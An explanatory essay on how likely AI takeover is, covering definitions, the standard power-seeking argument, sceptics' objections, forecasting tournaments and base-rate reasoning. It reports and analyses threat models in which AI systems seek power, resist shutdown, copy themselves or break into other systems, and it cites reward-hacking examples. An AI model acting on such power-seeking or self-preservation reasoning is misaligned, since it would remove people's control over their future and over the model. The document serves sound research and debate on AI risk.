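# The case for a low probability of AI takeover, and the objections to it

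## What a probability of AI takeover measures

An AI takeover is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people cannot take that control back. This has not happened, and leading AI researchers disagree about whether it could. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. LeCun has called an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". Bengio and Hinton take the threat seriously, as Bales (2024) notes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*.

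People on both sides often state their view as a percentage. This percentage is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim. It cannot be a measured frequency, since there are no past takeovers to count. Someone with a credence of one percent thinks a takeover is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from an urn of a hundred. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), one of the most detailed versions of the case for worry, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls his estimate subjective and highly unstable. He gives it anyway because he thinks a phrase like "significant risk" makes it harder for people to find out where they disagree.

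A reasonable threshold for calling the probability of AI takeover low is about one percent for the rest of this century, though there is no official one. Some forecasters and philosophers give estimates at or far below one percent, while others who know the same arguments give ten percent or more.

### Different events under one name

Disempowerment is humanity's loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not anyone dies. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. Every takeover involves disempowerment, but otherwise any one of these events can easily happen without the others.

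Suppose that AI systems come to own most of the economy and run the governments. They pay people well for whatever work is left but bar them from a handful of dangerous technologies. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people might suffer. They suffer domination if the systems hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they lose the means to build good daily lives, and disenfranchisement if humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation. In this scenario, people are disenfranchised and dominated by a power they never accepted. They are not incapacitated, because they eat well and spend their days much as they like. This takeover kills no one, but it may make extinction more likely later. Bales points out that many decisions today lie with people who care whether humanity continues, and a takeover removes that safeguard.

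If a small group used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI takeover, because the system would have done what its users asked and would not have taken control. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and note that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended. Bales also does not count it as a takeover when a group of humans uses AI to rule everyone else, because humans still hold the power.

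A gradual handover is harder to classify. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes people losing control in small steps under competitive pressure. Companies automate their internal decisions to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner. No system seizes anything, and people choose each step, though they may not have chosen the result. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, as long as people keep real decision rights and could still replace the systems or revise the arrangement. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI may even be the right path, if humanity chooses it deliberately and with full knowledge. The remaining case is a series of changes that people accept one at a time but would have refused as a whole. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt, decisive takeover with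 another slow route, in which accumulating harms weaken economies and political systems until a shock causes a collapse. A forecaster who finds the decisive takeover absurd and the slow routes very plausible could honestly report a tiny probability or a large one, depending on what the question covers.

Authors draw the boundary in different places, which makes their figures hard to compare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask whether humanity will "survive" AI. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, but not political control by AI systems that allow people a good deal of freedom in private life. The comfortable takeover described above would probably fall outside their estimate, though it fits Bales's definition of disenfranchisement. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026),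 in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on "loss of control" seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In that sense, people can lose control to some degree without any AI system gaining it. Such losses have long been possible, and no one who puts the probability of AI takeover at one percent is estimating them.

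Extinction through AI takeover can't be more likely than takeover, because every such extinction includes a takeover. Extinction through AI by any route, including misuse, could be more or less likely than takeover, because each can happen without the other.

### Deadlines and conditions

An estimate of the probability of AI takeover should also specify a date. Carlsmith asks about catastrophe by 2070, Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* reaches a conclusion about 2100, and Cappelen and colleagues have a few thousand years in mind. The probability that something will have happened by a given date stays the same or rises as the date moves later, so a person who expects the relevant AI systems to arrive late can consistently assign one percent to takeover by 2070 and thirty percent to takeover by 2200.

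A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Many questions about takeover are conditional on somebody building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The answer will usually be higher than the unconditional probability of takeover, which also covers futures where nobody builds superintelligence. The probability also depends on how capable the systems have to be, and neither Grace (2022) nor Carlsmith requires superintelligence. Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, has in mind systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Carlsmith requires systems that beat the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.

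People often give a probability of AI takeover without saying how much effort they assume will go into preventing it. An all-things-considered estimate accounts for whatever efforts the forecaster expects companies and governments to make. A forecaster might think takeover quite likely if nobody tried to prevent it, but very unlikely given the efforts they expect. Their low estimate would not be evidence that those efforts are unnecessary.

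### The standard argument

Most estimates, high or low, respond to roughly the same argument. Grace, a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, lays it out in three steps in order to look for holes in it. Carlsmith uses six premises. Put in terms of takeover, the two versions come to this:

1. People build AI systems that are very capable and that pursue goals, choosing their actions with the help of a good working model of the world.
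2. Some of these systems have goals that conflict with human interests, and they seek power as a means to those goals.
3. The systems gain power on a large scale, in spite of what people do to prevent it.
4. Humanity as a whole loses control of its future and cannot win it back.

Each premise takes the earlier ones as given, so a probability for any of them is a conditional probability.

The main reason to expect goal-directed systems is that they are useful, because a system that can work out how to achieve an objective saves its owner from having to. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. Carlsmith also requires "strategic awareness", meaning that the system's model of the world is good enough to predict, about as well as a person could, the effects of gaining computing power or being switched off. Neither goal-directedness nor strategic awareness requires consciousness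 or hatred of humans.

The conflict of goals arises because it is hard to get the intended goal into a machine that learns by trial and reward. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give two examples in *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of these arguments. Researchers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. Another system learned to gather virtual apples while fending off monsters, and kept picking up protective shields where there were no monsters. Those failures are harmless, but instrumental convergence would make similar failures dangerous in a far more capable system. This is the thesis that agents with many different goals would seek the same means, such as power and survival. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems could still use money to pay for computers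 to search for proofs.

Bales and colleagues give three ways such systems might succeed, which can combine. The systems may be far better than any human at the tasks that bring power. There may be a great many of them, since software is easy to copy. And people may give them power because they do useful work, as when an army hands over control of its drones. Carlsmith compares the situation with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up, but a capable system with a conflicting goal would also try to stop people from cleaning up.

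Carlsmith treats the last premise separately because power-seeking that does a trillion dollars of damage is still very far from permanently disempowering nearly everyone. Concluding that takeover would be an existential catastrophe requires a further premise, that a future controlled by AI would be drastically worse than what humanity could otherwise have had. Carlsmith thinks this very likely, but someone who expected AI systems to create a good future could believe in takeover and deny that it would be a catastrophe.

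Dung uses four premises to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Carlsmith draws a weaker conclusion, weighing each premise to reach a probability, initially about five percent. He also warns that catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false, so refuting one weakens the main route to catastrophe but does not rule out every other.

### What the sceptics doubt

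In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) usefully distinguish denying that AI poses any danger from doubting how far the danger extends. They then classify the doubts by the kind of mistake they see in each, which is less useful because it assumes the doubters are wrong. It is better to classify the doubts by which part of the standard argument each person rejects.

Some people think that very capable AI systems are centuries away, that the science will prove too hard, or that humanity will ban the work before such systems are built. Cappelen and colleagues call the last two a technical plateau and a cultural plateau. Doubt about timing alone lowers the probability of takeover this century, but not in later centuries.

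Others accept that AI systems could be highly intelligent but doubt that intelligence would give them power. Grace argues that humans get most of their power from what they inherit from a large society, and that a genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. An AI system that owns nothing, earns no wages and is widely distrusted might likewise be brilliant but gain little power.

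Doubts about motive are objections to the second premise. Grace imagines systems that plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, but never consider taking over the world for Walmart's sake, because nothing in their training made them pursue one aim by any means. Their values might also differ from ours no more than human values differ from one another. Other people think that some systems may well try to seize power, but that human defences will hold. They expect the early failures to be small enough to survive and to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps treaties. They also expect people to get better at detecting and disabling dangerous systems before any of them can succeed.

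The remaining doubt is about method and doesn't depend on any particular opinion about AI. Long arguments about the future, with many steps and no precedent, have a poor reputation. Carlsmith admits to feeling that the whole picture is "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions generally turn out wrong. Grace tests the argument by rewriting it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and have aims that only partly match the public's, yet few people expect them to end human control of the future. If the argument fails for corporations, its proponents need to identify and defend a relevant difference between corporations and AI, such as the fact that corporations consist of people.

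A person can hold more than one of these doubts, and only one of them requires expecting slow progress. Bales, for example, thinks radical improvements in AI are possible in the coming decades, but still guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

The difference matters when circumstances change. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a one percent probability to a takeover by 2100, and agree that only very capable, goal-directed AI could cause one. Ana thinks there is a two percent chance that anyone builds such AI by then, and a fifty percent chance of takeover if they do. Ben is almost certain that somebody will build it, and thinks the chance of takeover would then be one percent. If such AI arrives next year, Ana's estimate has to rise to about fifty percent, unless she finds a new reason to think takeover unlikely, while Ben's hardly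 changes. But Ben's low estimate rests entirely on doubts about power, motive, human defences or the argument itself, and the arrival of such AI will start to test those doubts.

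## Forecasters' estimates and the reasons behind them

Many of the published estimates below one percent come from superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts in scored tournaments. Higher estimates tend to come from experts in AI or AI risk. Researchers have usually asked both groups about extinction or mass death, and much less often about takeover.

### The 2022 tournament

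From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biological threats. Hadshar and the institute swap these two numbers in a summary, but they also count 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part. About thirty of the experts specialised in AI, and the expert figures on AI come only from them.

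In the tournament's four stages, participants made forecasts alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so participants also had to predict one another's answers to the long-range questions, and those who came closest scored best.

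The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at one in a million. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

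After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 percent to 6 percent. Doubts about timing explain part of the superforecasters' low estimate, but they think extinction this century is very unlikely even if AGI arrives, which makes them more like Ben than Ana in the earlier example.

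The teams also wrote down their reasons. Participants with low estimates pointed to the logistics of killing everyone, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little from the great effort of reaching them. They also expected people to defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and to refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems because of the danger. Participants with higher estimates thought people would hand over those systems anyway because doing so would be much more efficient. They also suggested that an AI system might attack first to avoid being switched off, or that AI systems might fight one another for resources and kill people in the process.

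The difficulty of killing people in remote villages is a good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but not to doubt takeover, which need not kill anyone. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38 percent could therefore consistently give a considerably higher estimate for takeover.

Tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088 percent for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24 percent. This would favour the low estimates if skill at predicting people's answers carried over to predicting events decades away, but nobody knows whether it does. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts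 with one another. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

People who gave AI a high risk also tended to give high risks to nuclear weapons and biological threats, according to the tournament's announcement, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from people's general outlook on danger rather than from what they know about AI. It is also unclear how much the experts knew. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the superforecaster Peter McCluskey reports meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute found that the groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

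### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The tournament changed few minds. Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent long enough on one another's arguments, or had not understood them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In this format, opponents practise stating each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

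The organisers recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below one percent in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above ten percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended some of them. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups does not show how common either view is.

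The participants spent eight weeks debating on an online forum and writing out reasons for their forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with one member of the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

Their estimates hardly moved. The sceptics' median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's median fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because policymakers had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Individual forecasts were less clearly divided than the medians suggest. By the end, the highest forecast among the sceptics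 was 2 percent and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 percent.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's main arguments well. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct. When they listed the concerned group's best arguments, they left out its claim that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Each group treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to justify expecting a different one.

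This study's definition of existential catastrophe is much narrower than the usual one. It covers extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. An AI takeover that left people alive and the economy growing would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had decided that takeover without such a collapse was more likely than they had thought.

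Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1 percent and the median concerned participant 32 percent. The sceptics thus thought mass death considerably more likely than permanent collapse, but the two groups remained far apart, so their disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive.

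### Where the two groups part

Both groups expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains of thinking by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent.

But the two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The organisers specified that AI would need at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The typical sceptic's forecasts therefore imply centuries in which AI is better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking, but people still largely determine what happens. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would continue to require humans. The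 Forecasting Research Institute still wants to investigate the reasons for this long delay.

The median sceptic expected humans to lose their dominant position eventually. This need not be a takeover, because people might hand over power willingly, but it is closer to one than extinction is. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, of at least one of several bad outcomes from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics thought it was spread more evenly over the thousand years. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and a question that stops at 2100 makes the two groups look further apart.

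Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement about AI risk. The groups differ on how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, including physical ones, and on how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction. Sceptics think killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and they have more confidence that society will respond to the danger in time.

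The groups also started from different views of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the history of species, in which the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

### What would change their minds

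The participants spent much of their time searching for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. They wanted questions that would have an answer by 2030, and they and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 quick forecasting questions.

A good crux would move a person's estimate a lot and has a reasonable chance of doing so. Suppose that someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent, and sees a 20 percent chance that some good news will arrive by 2030. With the news, their estimate would drop to 6.2 percent. Without it, their estimate would have to rise to 29.7 percent, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out at the present one:

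0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

A question like this is 5 to 10 percent as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least this informative.

The same arithmetic limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent can't think there is more than a one in ten chance that they will later raise it to 1 percent or more. If they thought so, their estimate would already have to be higher than 0.1 percent.

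One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who found theory unpersuasive but said real demonstrations of danger would sway them. Without one, the concerned group would worry somewhat less, because AI would have progressed for years without these abilities appearing. But participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

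Apart from this question, the groups would mostly need different evidence to change their forecasts. The questions that would most inform the sceptics' forecasts were about lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking by AI systems. For the concerned group, they were about progress in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to have the goals their developers intend. Both groups would also learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds.

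Economic growth from AI and progress in many of its abilities were weak cruxes. This makes sense for people who already thought powerful AI very likely by 2100. Progress that came decades earlier than a sceptic expected could still change their estimate, but it would not address their doubts about AI's motives or human defences.

Events in 2026 came closer to the evidence the sceptics had asked for. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The incidents fall short of the METR crux, because breaking into a server is not the same as copying oneself and resisting shutdown, and people had disabled some of the safeguards. But they are real cases of AI systems going beyond their tasks, which should matter more to the sceptics than another theoretical argument.

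### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about the same kind of catastrophe as in 2022, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave AI a 0.3 percent chance of causing one by 2030, 2 percent by 2050 and 5 percent by 2100.

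The organisers also asked experts to suppose that AI progress up to 2030 turned out to be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for an AI catastrophe:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
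|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written reasons, experts on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society and governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would be large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective rules.

Their forecasts for smaller disasters fit that expectation. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public gave 35 percent. Forecasters can therefore think serious harm is likely and still give a low estimate for catastrophe. The low estimate may even depend on that harm occurring, if people only tighten the rules after something has gone wrong.

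The expert median of 5 percent for 2100 is less than half the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022. The two groups were made up of different people and the earlier group was small, so the drop does not show that experts have become less worried.

In September 2026, the institute put similar questions to four leading AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July, so someone who trusts superforecasters because of their record has some reason to take these figures seriously too. But the models may partly be repeating what people have written about AI risk, and a good record on short-run questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

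### Higher estimates

People who work on reducing existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in this field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent. The question covered every cause, not only AI, and unlike the questions in the 2022 tournament, it included disempowerment. One attendee put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The group is also highly selected, since few people would make a career of reducing a risk they considered negligible.

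Some good forecasters, not only activists, give high estimates. In September 2022, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with an excellent record in public competitions, estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe stopped AI development first. The estimate is for takeover, not extinction.

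AI researchers in general fall somewhere in between. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One group gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within the next hundred years. A second group estimated the chance that this would ever happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 percent. A third group estimated the chance that AI would ever cause the same outcome in any way, and their median was 5 percent. The third question included everything covered by the second, so its outcome can't be less likely, and the answers therefore depended partly on the wording.

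*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This is an opinion about policy, and someone with a low estimate of takeover risk could share it. One of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Some alarming figures are for much smaller disasters. A 2026 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland found that experts gave about a 20 percent chance of AI causing catastrophic harm within five years. A million deaths was enough to count as catastrophic, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026). The institute's panel estimated the chance of roughly 800 million deaths, and its median for 2030 was 0.3 percent.

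Famous people in AI also state probabilities of doom, often without defining doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 10 to 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton gave 10 to 20 percent, but added that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

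In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, as TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports. Coxon wrote that no other human activity was as dangerous as developing AI. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, explains that this estimate covered the next ten years and assumed a future without proper safeguards, and that Hubinger considered current risks low. Even allowing for that condition, the estimate is far higher than that of the median superforecaster, who in 2022 gave AI extinction a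 0.03 percent chance by 2050.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November, he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). This is the probability that such a system will exist, not that it will take over.

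Laboratory researchers who have resigned over the danger from AI, or publicly warned about it, have seen systems that outsiders have not, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they are not a representative sample of laboratory staff, because someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to do either.

| Event | Deadline | Group | Date of estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
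| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | Superforecasters | 2022 | 0.38% |
| Same | 2100 | AI experts | 2022 | 3% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.13% |
| Same | 2100 | AI experts | 2022 | 12% |
| Same | 2100 | Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 5% |
| Same | 2100 | Four AI models | September 2026 | 12.3% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Sceptics | April–May 2023 | 1% |
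| Same | 2100 | Concerned group | April–May 2023 | 32% |
| AI causes extinction or million-year collapse | 2100 | Sceptics | May 2023 | 0.12% |
| Same | 2100 | Concerned group | May 2023 | 20% |
| AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 5% |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Summit attendees | February 2026 | 25% |
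| Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | Samotsvety | September 2022 | 25% |
| AI kills all humans, without proper safeguards | Ten years | Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% |

Differences between the questions explain some of the spread in these numbers, but not all of it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same questions at the same time, and their medians still differed by a factor of six for catastrophe and eight for extinction. None of the superforecasters' figures in the table is an estimate of takeover. They would support an estimate below one percent for takeover by 2100 only if nearly every takeover would also kill most of humanity, and many people on both sides doubt this.

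## Arguments from base rates and the history of technology

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new case. People planning a renovation, for instance, tend to estimate the time better by asking how long their neighbours' renovations took than by adding up the steps of their own. This method is hard to apply to AI takeover because none has ever happened. That alone doesn't make the probability zero, since every kind of event that has happened had a first occurrence.

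### From "never" to a number

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this situation in the eighteenth century. Suppose that an event has the same chance of happening in every period, and that nobody knows what that chance is. Before looking at the record, treat every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each period that passes without the event then makes the high values less plausible. After n such periods, the chance that the next one will also pass without the event is (n+1)/(n+2). To find the chance of getting through m more periods, multiply the chances for each:

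(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+m)/(n+m+1) = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

Each denominator except the last cancels the numerator that follows it. The chance of at least one event in the next m periods is what remains when this is subtracted from one:

m/(n+m+1)

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the field's name to the funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting from that summer, AI research has gone 70 years without a takeover, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 74/145, or about 51 percent, for a takeover in the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. Counting 10,000 years of civilisation instead gives 74/10,075, or about 0.7 percent, and counting the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed gives about 0.02 percent. The estimates differ only in how many years without a takeover the forecaster counts.

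None of these numbers deserves much trust. The rule assumes that the chance is the same every year, but no machine in ancient Egypt or in 1960 could have taken control of humanity. Those years would have passed without a takeover whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, so they are not evidence either way. Only years in which AI systems could have taken over and did not would be informative, and there may have been none. With n = 0, the formula gives 74/75, or nearly 99 percent, but that result comes entirely from the starting assumption that every possible value of the yearly chance is equally likely.

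A forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to compare with the new one. A good reference class contains cases where the event could have happened and that resemble the new case in the ways that matter. People have proposed several reference classes for AI, and these lead to very different estimates.

### Feared inventions and failed prophecies

The researcher Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, counted inventions instead of years, using a timeline of historic inventions to find those that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. These fell into about ten categories, and none ended humanity. Freitas-Groff used a variant of Laplace's rule that initially gives more weight to chances near 0 and 100 percent. After n harmless cases, it puts the chance of disaster in the next one at 1/(2n+2), which for ten categories is 1/22, or 4.5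 percent. Laplace's own rule would give 1/12, or about 8 percent. Counting each invention separately gives about ninety cases and lowers Freitas-Groff's estimate to 0.5 percent.

To get an estimate below one percent from this class, a forecaster therefore has to divide it into narrower cases or use other information. Freitas-Groff thinks the results are probably too high, because the starting assumption ignores everything else people know about how hard humanity is to kill. But a record of ten cases can't rule out a large risk. If each of the ten categories had carried a 37 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1 percent chance of surviving them all.

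The reference class also leaves out why the old fears were wrong. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They ruled this out by calculating the physics, not by counting earlier inventions that had proved harmless. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a machine that is better than people at planning.

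Sceptics also point to the long record of failed predictions of doom. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and preachers have set dates for the end of the world for centuries. Alarm about AI is not new either. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace today's debate to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 urged people to prepare for a sudden leap to superhuman machines. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), finds it strange that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic caused such a panic when others had been giving the same warning for years. Sinha (2026) writes in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that fears about AI safety have taken over public debate at least once a year since 2023.

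This is a good reason not to become more worried every time someone repeats the warning, but a weaker reason to think the warning false. Coxon's prediction was about the end of this decade, so it has not yet failed. Other warnings were conditional. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, is about what would follow if somebody built a superintelligent machine, which nobody has yet done. Similarly, if a doctor tells a smoker every year that smoking may kill them, the smoker's survival so far doesn't show that the doctor was wrong.

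### What survivors cannot see

Predictions of human extinction are also unusual because no one would survive to see one come true. People who look back at their own history will therefore find no human extinction, whether the risk was tiny or they were very lucky.

In one thought experiment, 500 inhabited planets are safe and another 500 each have a 90 percent chance of losing everyone on them within a thousand years. At the end of that time, about 500 safe planets and 50 dangerous ones still have inhabitants. Survivors on both kinds of planet see the same history without extinction. Someone picked at random from the surviving planets would probably be on a safe one, which suggests that survival is still some evidence of safety. Philosophers dispute whether survivors may reason this way about themselves, since they could not have found themselves on a dead planet.

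One way to avoid survivorship bias is to look at extinctions that people can observe. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated natural extinction risk from how long other human species lasted. In Freitas-Groff's tables, the rate is about 5 in a million per year based on the Neanderthals and 0.6 in a million based on *Homo erectus*. Even the higher rate comes to less than 0.04 percent over 74 years. Risk estimates for human-made threats such as nuclear war need less correction, because these threats have existed too briefly for survivorship to distort the record much.

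The problem is also much smaller for takeover than for extinction. People could live through an AI takeover and remember it, so they can be confident that none has happened. They can still infer little from this, because for nearly all of history no AI could have attempted one.

### Other threats and other species

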